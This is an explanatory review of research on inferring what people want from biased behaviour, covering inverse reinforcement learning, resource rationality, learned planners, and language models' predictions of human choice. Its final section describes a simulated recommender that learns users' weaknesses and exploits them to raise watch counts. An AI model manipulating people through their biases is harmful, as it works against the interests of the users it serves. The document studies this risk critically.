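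This is good evidence that small errors in a model needn't be disastrous, but the task was much easier than understanding the smoker. The researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of a policy copied from the players, which moves it directly toward the truth, as a new theory of bias might not. The players also had one known goal, described by a single number. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative result about discount rates can disappear when only one event carries reward, and landing on a pad is close to that. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward function, which sets aside the problem in the gym.

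### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that errors can make preferences easier to infer, provided the observer knows what the errors are. In the café example, an actor who doesn't discount walks to the café whether the meal is worth 7 or 70, so the walk shows only that the meal is worth more than the donut's 6. A naive actor with k = 1 stops for the donut unless the meal is worth more than 12. If this actor walks on, the observer learns that the meal is worth more than twice as much as the donut.

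Chan and colleagues used simulated actors because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward function. They started from the standard rule for planning, in which the value of a situation is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of whatever follows. They changed one part of this rule at a time to produce biased actors, such as ones who were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, or discounted hyperbolically. They ran these actors in 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions each. For every bias except one, some strength of the bias let the observer learn more than it could from a perfectly rational actor. The exception came from prospect theory, a model of choice in which losses weigh more than gains.

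In a driving simulation, an actor who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one the actor had. An actor who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so the observer learned about as much as from the answer to one yes-or-no question.

An observer that treated these actors' biases as random noise could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It often did much better when it knew the kind of bias but not its strength. Even an observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, looking only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply, did better than one that assumed noise. Knowing about the pull of immediate pleasure might therefore help an observer of the smoker a lot,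 even with a poor estimate of k.

These simulated actors each had one bias, though, while real people have several at once. Researchers using this approach also have to decide which biases to include. Others try to derive the biases from limits on computation or learn them from data.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite 2021 work by Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell as showing that people's uncertainty can similarly help an observer infer their rewards. A doctor who always knows which patients are ill will treat exactly those patients, however she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. But if she can't be sure and starts treating once the chance of illness reaches 20 per cent, she must consider a missed illness four times as bad as a needless treatment.

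### Actors who change

In all of these models, the actor's way of choosing stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study learners who change as they find out what they like, as someone might try several genres of film before settling on thrillers. What an observer can infer depends on the kind of learner.

A *no-regret* learner loses less and less per choice, on average, compared with always making the best choice. An observer can work out which option the learner likes best, but in general nothing else about its preferences. Someone who watches only thrillers from the first evening might find every other genre dreadful or just as good.

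The second kind of learner works out the true rewards over time but remains noisily rational, and so goes on choosing a worse film now and then. How often they do this shows how much worse they find it. If β is 1 and someone ends up choosing thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent, the difference in reward is

$$\log \frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

Early choices distort these percentages because the learner made them before knowing what they liked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error, and the average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough. But the method requires the observer to know β, and it has not yet been tested experimentally. It also assumes that the learner's estimates approach the truth, so it does not fit a smoker who misjudges the ten-thousandth cigarette as badly as the first.

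How far ahead people plan can also vary from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a planner from several policies that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. A separate network sets the weight of each policy according to the current situation. They fitted the planner to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Near a vehicle, the fitted planner gave more weight to policies with less foresight for pedestrians, but to those with more foresight for drivers.

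These are the proportions of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes the researchers had held back:

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Foresight that varies by situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying actions without inferring rewards | 0.689 | 0.794 |

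Assuming that foresight varies gives clearly better predictions than the standard assumption. But the method that copied actions predicted best, and it doesn't model what anyone wants, so accuracy here is poor evidence that an inferred reward is right. The inferred rewards hardly depended on the new planner. The rewards from Kim and colleagues' method had an average correlation with the standard method's of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, and two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better than that, if at all.

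## Biases as the result of limited thinking

An observer that built every known bias into its model of the planner would need a formula and a strength for each, as it does for hyperbolic discounting, and would still have to guess which of them mattered in a new situation. *Resource rationality* promises a shorter list of assumptions. It is the view that people make the best use of limited time, attention and computation, so that many biases are side effects of saving effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental shortcut, or *heuristic*, as the one with the highest value of

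$$\text{expected value of the result} \;-\; \text{expected cost of the thinking}$$

Thinking about a decision takes time and mental effort that the person could have used for something else. People don't work out what they are giving up before each decision, because that would take more thought than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that most of the shortcuts people use already come from evolution, childhood development and experience.

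Anchoring shows how the time thinking takes can lead to a predictable error. Suppose someone guesses the price of a used bicycle, starting from a number that is £16 too high. Each round of thinking halves the error, and the person loses 1 point for each pound of error left at the end. If they also lose 1.5 points for each round, they reduce the error to £8, then £4, then £2, and stop, because another round would save only 1 point. If they are in a hurry and lose 3 points for each round, they stop at £4. This example simplifies an analysis that Lieder and Griffiths describe, in which people stop adjusting a first guess when more accuracy isn't worth the time.

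Noisy rationality would also produce wrong guesses, but they would be too low as often as too high. The chance of a mistake would also depend only on how much the options differ in value. Someone choosing between £10 and £20 in cash would therefore make a mistake as often as someone choosing between two phone contracts that differ by £10. If mistakes result from limited thinking, people would make more of them with the contracts, which are harder to compare.

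Lieder and Griffiths review many biases that researchers have traced to limited resources. In one kind of experiment, people repeatedly choose between two buttons. If one button pays 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the best policy is to press the first every time, but people press it about 70 per cent of the time. Edward Vul and colleagues calculated that if pressing a button takes at most three times as long as imagining what it will pay, the best use of time is to imagine a single outcome and act on it. Someone who does this will press the better button 70 per cent of the time. A noisy-rationality model can match that figure only if the modeller chooses β to fit it.

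A successful prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation found after the fact, and there has been at least one such prediction. A computer search for the most efficient way to choose among bets found a shortcut that psychologists hadn't described. A person using it considers only the most likely event and takes the first bet that pays enough if that event happens. In a later experiment, people used this shortcut in the kind of decision where it is the best strategy. But people are not perfectly efficient. In studies of planning, they achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and their mental steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time.

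### What people leave out of the picture

People can save effort by considering fewer plans, but also by planning with a simpler picture of the world. Someone crossing a living room has to allow for the coffee table and the sofa but can forget about the lamp in the corner. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call this *value-guided construal*. A construal c is a picture that contains only some of the objects, and its value is

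$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who believes the picture, U is how well that plan would work in the real room, and |c| is the number of objects in the picture. A picture without the sofa may lead to a plan that looks perfect but ends in a fall, which lowers U. Adding the lamp carries a penalty of 1 and doesn't improve the plan, so the best picture leaves it out.

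In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of obstacles that the model was more likely to include in its picture. An increase of one standard deviation in that probability was associated with an increase of about 0.13 in rated awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

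People might just remember whatever they looked at or passed, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. Afterwards, participants saw two obstacles and chose which one had been in the maze. Two other groups took the same memory test without having planned a route. One had looked at the mazes for as long as the planners did, and the other had followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a planner's path. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered when the researchers controlled for what these two groups remembered.

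In another version, people could see an obstacle only while they held the mouse over it, and they were more likely to inspect the obstacles the model kept. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. They removed each predictor in turn from the combined analysis, and removing the model caused the largest or second-largest drop in fit on all nine measures from the planning experiments.

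This is good evidence that people attend to what matters for their plans, but it doesn't show how they know what matters. Seven obstacles allow 128 pictures, and the model makes a plan for each, which is much more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good picture with little computation.

### A driver who doesn't notice the ice

What people notice also depends on what they are used to. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota looks out for ice, while someone from southern California may not. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add such habits to value-guided construal as a bias H, which makes some pictures more likely than their value would justify:

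$$P(c) \propto \exp(\text{VOR}(c) + H(c))$$

Suppose a driver can avoid ice on the road by going a few metres further. Driving over the ice carries a 0.2 chance of a crash, which has a penalty of 100 points, so the expected loss is 20 points. Noticing the ice has a penalty of 1 point, so if we ignore the extra metres, noticing it is worth 20 − 1 = 19 points.

| Bias about ice | Net advantage of noticing it | Chance that the driver notices it |
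|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | Almost 1 |
| −10 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| −19 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −100 | −81 | Almost 0 |

A driver with a bias of −10 is still careful, but one with a bias of −100 drives straight over the ice. Standard IRL assumes that the driver knows the ice is there, so it would infer that this driver doesn't mind a crash. An assistant that believed this would have no reason to warn them.

*Attention-aware inverse planning* instead tries to infer the bias from the driving. For each possible bias, the observer works out which pictures the driver would probably have formed and how the driver would have driven with each. It then chooses the bias that makes the observed trips most probable.

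Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world. Each driver made 125 trips and had its own biases, ranging from −50 to 50, about ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The observer recovered the biases about ice and cones well but those about parked cars poorly. Hitting a cone lost the driver 10 points, while hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the trip. The danger of hitting a car usually outweighed the bias, so drivers with different biases about parked cars drove alike. A bias that never affects the driving does no harm on these roads, but it could on another road where the danger is just small enough for the bias to outweigh it.

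Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether IRL could describe a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice. They gave the IRL observer the true penalties for hitting cones and cars, and let it add a reward for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount rate. The best resulting model drove more erratically than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach its destination. The real driver visited two ice patches about equally often, but the model mostly visited only one of them. This was a single scenario, which they had picked to show that IRL can fail. A reward function that scored every move separately could have fitted better, as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner did with the smoker, but it wouldn't help predict what the driver would do on another road.

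For a more realistic test, they put 215 simulated drivers into ten scenes chosen from traffic recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other vehicles followed paths that real people had driven. The biases now concerned how those vehicles were moving, such as whether one was on course to collide with the driver. The observer reliably recovered all three biases from 80 trips per driver, about 12 minutes of driving.

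The drivers in every experiment were synthetic, though, and Banerjee and colleagues generated their behaviour with the same kind of model that the observer used to interpret it. So the method can recover the biases of drivers who fit the model, but nobody has yet used it to show that real drivers fit the model. The observer also knew what the drivers wanted. Without that knowledge, it couldn't tell from a trip over the ice whether the driver dreaded crashes but didn't see the ice, or saw it and didn't care. A passenger could find out by pointing out the ice. If the driver then steers around it, the driver minds crashing, provided the remark changed only what the driver noticed.

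### Recognising a plan that failed

People often fail because they didn't think far enough ahead, but others can usually still tell what they were trying to do. Even 18-month-old infants offer help to an adult whose plan has failed. Models of noisy rationality handle such cases poorly because they assume that a person knows how good every action is in the long run and only occasionally chooses a worse one by mistake.

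Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an actor who plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. Each time, the actor has a random *search budget*, the number of positions they consider before acting. Very small and very large budgets are both rare. The actor chooses which position s to consider next according to

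$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s, g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where c is the cost of getting to s, h is a rough guess at the distance from there to the goal g, and γ sets how random the search is. This resembles the formula for noisy rationality, but here it describes what the actor thinks about. When the budget runs out, the actor heads for the last position considered.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model in a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. An actor whose rough guess ignores doors may use their only key to get closer to the red gem, and then find that a second door blocks the way and the other keys are out of reach.

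Suppose an observer thinks that an actor who wants the red gem would make the mistake of opening the door 30 per cent of the time, and that an actor who wants the yellow gem, which needs no key, would open it 1 per cent of the time. If both goals seemed equally likely before, opening the door makes red thirty times as likely as yellow. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that yellow is more likely, because they would expect an actor who wanted the red gem to know that opening the door puts it out of reach forever, and so almost never to open it.

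*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people watched an actor try to reach a gem and judged which one it wanted. As soon as the first door opened, they chose the red gem, although they could see that the actor would never get it. The limited-search model made the same inference, while the noisy-rationality model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow. Across 16 films, the limited-search model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people. In films where the actor only took a wrong step and corrected it, models that allowed only for random slips matched people's judgments slightly better.

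Alanqary and colleagues also allowed the actor to be temporarily mistaken about the goal itself. In a second experiment, an actor stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" first built "paer". People recognised the intended word once all four letters were in the stack, despite the wrong order.

In an earlier pilot study with eight people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between their model and human judgments, compared with 0.51 for a version of IRL with noisy rationality. They also tested the method on five people who played the games themselves. Three quarters of the way through, the observer's top guess was correct in 79 per cent of the gem mazes, which had three possible goals, and in 73 per cent of the word puzzles, which had five. The sample was small, but unlike the driving studies, this test used real human behaviour, and the right answer didn't depend on onlookers'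 opinions.

Limited search makes the observer's work easier too. The observer no longer has to find the best plan for every possible goal in advance, and can extend its guesses about the actor's plan as the actor moves. In the gem mazes, this method took 3.3 seconds to start, compared with 55 minutes for the standard method. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), from the same line of work, removes the fixed list of goals, so an observer that sees the letter *i* placed on top of *n* can propose "pink" as a possible goal without being given the word.

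### Whether a cost of thinking can explain anything

Limited search can explain why someone forgot about a second door, but it doesn't explain the smoker well, because the smoker may have thought about quitting for years. Lieder and Griffiths point out that habits save thought, but for a smoker that benefit is small compared with the harm to their health. An observer could still model the smoker as resource-rational by assuming that overriding the habit takes enormous effort. But if the observer is free to choose how much effort to assume, it could make almost any behaviour look resource-rational.

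The method that Lieder and Griffiths recommend can lead to this problem, because researchers using it revise their assumptions about mental limits when a model doesn't fit. They acknowledge the danger of explaining away behaviour that is truly irrational. They propose measuring the limits separately, for example with tests of memory or processing speed, or, failing that, judging a model by how well it predicts things it wasn't designed to explain. They admit that such measurements are still difficult.

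Fleig-Goldstein (2026) offers a partial defence, arguing that models which assume more rationality are easier to refute. Researchers therefore have a reason to start with a fully rational model and add limits only where people depart from it. This supports a research method, but not any particular assumption about how hard it is to override a habit. If the observer overestimates that difficulty, it will conclude that the smoker badly wants to quit, and if it underestimates it, that the smoker is content.

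### Efficient for whose goals

Lieder and Griffiths suggest calling something a bias only if it violates resource rationality. By that definition, the actor who ran out of keys may have had no bias, because thinking further ahead might not have been worth the effort on average. But an assistant that can easily search further should still mention the second door. Helping people requires knowing what they would choose with more thought, whether or not it was sensible of them to stop thinking when they did.

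Human thinking may also be efficient for goals other than the ones people have today. Evolution favoured whatever helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, argue that modern goals such as producing scientific knowledge are the wrong standard for judging human rationality from an evolutionary point of view. That may be a fair defence of the human mind, but it is a problem for an observer who infers what people want by assuming that they think efficiently in pursuit of it.

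Lieder and Griffiths note that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far more harmful than confusing two edible ones, so a well-adapted mind should be wary of mushrooms. In a supermarket, where the mushrooms are safe, the same wariness might lead a shopper to pass up mushrooms they would have enjoyed. An observer who assumed that the wariness served the shopper's goals would conclude that the shopper doesn't like mushrooms.

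## Learning the pattern of human error from data

Researchers have to guess how people go wrong before they can infer what people want, whether they list biases one at a time or derive them from limits on thinking. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what a wrong guess could lead to. A graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late. The student has underestimated the work, as people often do. But an observer that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

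The alternative is to have a neural network learn the planner from behaviour, whatever its errors turn out to be.

### Learning the planner and the rewards together

Shah and colleagues used a network that imitates a standard planning algorithm, which works out how good each square of a map is from the squares around it. The network takes a map W and a reward function R and returns the probability of each move. Its adjustable weights θ determine how it plans, so different weights can express overconfidence, short-sightedness or an error nobody has named. The observer looks for the weights and rewards that together come closest to the observed policy π:

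$$\min_{\theta,\,R}\ \text{mismatch}\big(f_\theta(W, R),\ \pi\big)$$

This fails on its own because, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows, a planner that seeks rewards makes the same moves as one that avoids their opposites. Assuming that the actor plans the same way on all similar maps doesn't help, because it could avoid rewards on all of them. Shah and colleagues therefore tried adding one of two assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the actor's rewards on some of the maps, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards on the rest. In the other, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that the actor was close to optimal, so the researchers first trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then let it adjust to the observed actor.

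The actors were simulations moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, and two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each came with and without random noise, making twelve kinds in all. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the best possible true reward the plan collected.

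| How the observer modelled the actor | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner from maps with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no starting point | 3% |

Shah told Filan in an interview that knowing some of the rewards helped less than he had expected. The whole advantage over the near-optimal version came from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Filan suggested getting known rewards from real people by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, but only to people who treat probabilities correctly. Much of the evidence for bias concerns people who don't.

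All five observers in the table used the same kind of network, and the network was itself a source of error. When the actor planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98 per cent of the reward, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that switching to a network lost more reward than learning the bias gained. Their own figures are more favourable to learning than that. The exact planner assumed an actor who made no random errors, and for a noisily rational actor it recovered only 9 per cent of the reward, compared with 91 per cent for the learned planners. Over all twelve kinds of actor, the exact planner averaged 72 per cent. An exact planner with noise built in would have been a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

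The assumption that someone plans in the same way everywhere looks doubtful outside grids. Shah and colleagues call it very strong, because people may think differently in different tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in language models. It estimated each model's preferences and decision errors from its answers to questions designed to reveal them, then predicted how the model would play several games. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted, so either its errors or its preferences had changed with the task.

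Later work has moved towards real people. Kim and colleagues, for example, fitted a planner with varying foresight to pedestrians and drivers. Shah told Filan that he doubted his paper would matter for aligning very capable AI, although an assistant would have to account for human biases at some point. He expected such an assistant to learn mostly by reading, asking people and checking its plans with them, and only a little by watching what they do.

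### Thirteen thousand gambles

To learn human errors, a network needs many examples, and gambles are a cheap way to collect them. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published *choices13k*, which contains people's answers to 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. *SimBench* (2025) gives an example in which machine A pays $26 with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise takes away $1, while machine B pays $21 with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise $23. On average A pays $24.65 and B pays $21.10, but only A can lose money.

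Most theories of such choices give a gamble the value

$$V = \sum_i w(p_i)\, u(x_i)$$

where x is what an outcome pays, p is its probability, u is how much the payment matters to the person and w is how much weight the probability gets. Someone who takes the higher average uses both numbers as they stand. Expected utility theory lets u curve, so that a second $26 can matter less than the first. Prospect theory lets w curve as well. If a person treats 5 per cent as though it were 20 per cent, and 95 as though it were 80, then A is worth 20.6 to them and B is worth 21.4, so they choose B.

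Psychologists used to choose these curves by hand. Peterson and colleagues kept the formula but had neural networks learn the curves from the data. Then they relaxed the formula step by step, until a network predicted the choice directly from both gambles, without any theory. The less constrained networks predicted better, because how people value a gamble depends partly on the alternative. Peterson and colleagues favoured a model called a *mixture of theories*, which has two versions of each curve and a network that weights them according to the gambles on offer. It predicted nearly as well as the network without a theory, and psychologists could still interpret it.

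A network may not be necessary once the data exist. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automatic search for formulas that fit the same choices. One formula, a version of prospect theory, reached 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.33 per cent for a network that kept the structure of prospect theory but learned its curves from the data. For this narrow kind of decision, a short formula therefore captures human error about as well as the more flexible network.

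*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) also suggests where the errors may come from. The researchers trained a language model on expected-value calculations, then used its internal representations to predict people's choices. The predictions were best when amounts and probabilities appeared in the training problems as often as they do in real life. This fits the resource-rational idea that the mind is tuned to the problems it usually meets.

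### Centaur

Choices between gambles show little about how people learn, remember or explore. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues present Centaur, a single model meant to cover all of these behaviors. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in plain language, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Given a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

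Centaur predicted the behavior of participants left out of its training better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted behavior well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, altered its structure or moved to a domain that Psych-101 doesn't cover. The extra training also brought the network's internal activity closer to recordings of human brain activity. Hand-written models of bias are far narrower. Prospect theory, as the paper points out, doesn't explain how people learn or plan.

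Critics have mostly accepted that Centaur predicts behaviour well, but they dispute what follows from that. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it does not specify a mechanism by which a mind would produce the choices. The same method could fit data that had nothing to do with minds.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the *two-step task*. A participant picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and may find a reward there. If a reward follows an unusual transition, someone who has understood the task will switch to the option that usually leads to that place, but many people repeat their previous choice. Centaur reproduces the human spread between these two strategies. According to the critique, it does so with no explicit mechanism for working out where an option leads.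 Its predictions of individual choices are also far from certain. Their average score corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

Part of what Binz and colleagues claim is more modest than some of this criticism suggests. They say that models like Centaur can guide the search for cognitive theories, and they include a case study of this. An accurate predictor is useful for that even if nobody understands it, because it shows how much of people's behaviour a proposed theory has yet to explain.

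The missing mechanism matters for preference learning because inferring what someone wants requires a planner that the observer can run with different reward functions. Centaur predicts the policy directly. A researcher could tell it that a participant wants to quit smoking and see how its predictions change, but it would be relying on whatever it had learned about people who say such things. We can't tell how well Centaur does this from its success at predicting choices in experiments where the instructions already state the goal.

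### What language models expect people to do

Ordinary language models also learn about people, from the text that people write. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested what five of these models had learned. They used the gambles in choices13k and the cards with sweets and electric shocks that Jern and colleagues had shown to students.

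For the gambles, they asked each model what a participant would choose. They compared its predictions with the real choices and with a rule that always takes the gamble with the higher average payment. These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

| Who predicted or chose | With people's real choices | With the higher-average rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
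| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People themselves | – | 0.48 |

The strongest models predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the higher average payoff, which people often don't. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, it predicted less rational choices, and these predictions were closer to what the humans had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all.

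Part of this could be an artefact, because a model that reasons first tends to give the same answer every time and so can't show that people split 60 to 40. But Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each gamble, and found much the same pattern. The models also did more than apply the rule. GPT-4o's predictions have a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, compared with 0.48 for the rule, so where GPT-4o departed from the rule, it tended to be closer to people's choices.

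With the cards, the models had to infer preferences from choices. Ranking 47 cards at once was too hard for them, so the researchers had them compare all 1,081 pairs and built the rankings from the results. GPT-4o's ranking for sweets correlated at 0.97 with the students' ranking. For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the students' and at 0.74 with the best rational model's. This suggests that GPT-4o tended to match the students where they departed from that model.

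Liu and colleagues conclude that language models, like people, assume others act rationally, but that the models don't reproduce how people actually choose. This would explain why simulated people can seem lifelike but behave unlike real ones. The cards can't show that the models infer preferences correctly, because the answers counted as right were the students' opinions. The cards also showed nobody making a systematic mistake. A language model that assumes gamblers are rational may still have learned a great deal about smokers from what thousands of them have written about trying to stop.

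### Newer models

Much of the more recent research tests what language models choose for themselves rather than what they expect people to choose. In these tests, newer models more consistently choose the option with the higher average payoff. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 accepted 99 per cent of gambles that paid more on average than a sure amount and 3 per cent of those that paid less, while the older and smaller GPT-4o mini accepted 83 and 54 per cent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to both 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the leading models trained to reason had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the higher-average rule, compared with 0.14 for people. The gap is wide partly because the researchers used only three pairs of gambles and picked ones on which people tend to break the rule.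 Comparisons between related models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the models to follow the rule more closely.

Two studies come closer to testing what models expect. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which everyone names a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds and the average is 30, the number closest to 20 wins. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of each other would all say 0. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they expected their human opponents to be more logical than they were.

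The other study concerns *digital twins*, language models that answer questions as a particular person would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports an accuracy of 68 to 72 per cent over 17 tasks. In one task, every model followed the best policy, which is to pick the likelier outcome every time, although only 30 per cent of people do. In an anchoring task about the number of African countries, several models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54, and so failed to simulate people who don't know it. The best model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 effects found in people, and the worst reproduced 5.

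Instructions can also make models behave less rationally. When prompted to act like humans, the GPT models in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reproduced people's bias towards leaving things as they are. They matched the size of the bias in the group much better than they predicted individual decisions, for which GPT-5's precision reached only 0.615.

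Even when a model shows the same bias as people, the cause can be different. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between ordinary and premium versions of products. All of them chose the premium version more often when the purchase was described as a treat, as people do. According to the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because thinking of a purchase as a treat makes them pay less attention to price and more to quality. Among the ten models they could test for this, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both less attention to price and more to quality. An observer that used a model without both changes as its planner might predict purchases correctly at current prices but incorrectly once prices changed.

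### Predicting a choice without knowing whether it was a mistake

Suppose all these difficulties disappeared, and a model predicted every choice everyone would make. It would predict that a certain customer picks machine B. The customer may dislike any chance of losing, in which case an assistant should pick B for them too. Or they may be treating a 5 per cent chance as 20 per cent, in which case they would probably want the assistant to pick A. Both explanations fit the choice, and prospect theory can represent the first by bending u and the second by bending w. More choices could show which curve is bent, but calling a bent w a mistake would still require a normative assumption.

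The grid experiments show that an observer can predict behaviour well without inferring the right rewards. Besides scoring the inferred rewards, Shah and colleagues tested how well each observer predicted the actor's moves after the walls had changed position. The observer that learned everything together from no starting point predicted the perfect planner best, getting 72 per cent of the moves right, compared with 64 per cent for the observer that started near optimal. It was also ahead for the naive hyperbolic discounter, by 71 per cent to 62. Yet the rewards it inferred earned only 3 per cent of what was available, so choosing between the two observers by their predictions would have meant choosing the one that inferred worse rewards.

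Starting with a near-optimal planner worked because the simulated actors were fairly good at getting what they wanted. It is unlikely to work for the smoker, who fails at the same thing most days. A network that started this way could fit the smoker's behavior by altering the planner or by adding a reward for smoking, and the second change might well be easier to learn.

People write about which of their own and other people's actions were mistakes, and choice data lack this information. A language model trained on such writing can infer that the smoker probably wants to quit. The inference relies on people's shared judgments about motives, including any errors in them. A larger dataset of choices between gambles would not have supplied those judgments.

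### Systems that know where people are weak

Gorman and Armstrong argue that an AI system should learn as much as possible about what people want and as little as possible about how they go wrong, because a system that can tell preferences from errors can also exploit the errors. A system that has learned only people's preferences has to offer them something they value in order to influence them, while one that has learned only their weaknesses can influence them only by exploiting those weaknesses.

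Their simulated video recommender shows how the incentive arises. Let Δ_R be the distance between a video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Then

$$P(\text{watches to the end}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2} \qquad\quad \text{value to the user} = 10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$$

A video that suits the user well but has few tricks might have squared distances of 0.05 and 0.65. The user finishes it half the time, and it is worth 5 to them. A poorer video with well-aimed tricks might have squared distances of 0.2 and 0.1. The user finishes it 74 per cent of the time, and it is worth −10 to them. A recommender that earns a point for each finished video will show the poorer video.

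The trend over time in the simulation is more troubling than the final scores. A recommender that started with only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, but as it learned from what the user watched, it also learned the user's weaknesses and recommended worse videos. A recommender that started with no information about the user eventually followed the same trend. Withholding information about human error from a system protects people only temporarily if the system can observe them and benefits from their mistakes.

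This weakens Gorman and Armstrong's advice to have AI systems learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. An assistant that has learned that the smoker wants to quit, and observes a cigarette at every coffee break, has also learned the smoker's weakness, even if no one taught it about biases. Gorman and Armstrong accept that knowledge of people's preferences leads to knowledge of their behaviour, and so to power over them. Their advice is better understood as a recommended order, in which the system learns most of what people want, and has the goal of helping them get it, before it has much influence.

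The simulation points to a more basic remedy, changing what the system is rewarded for. The recommender that always chose the video the user would most enjoy could have known all the user's weaknesses without doing harm. But in practice, companies can measure finished videos and clicks far more easily than enjoyment. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment on a real recommender in which some clicks came from people who couldn't find what they were looking for, so a system rewarded for clicks would have made searching harder.

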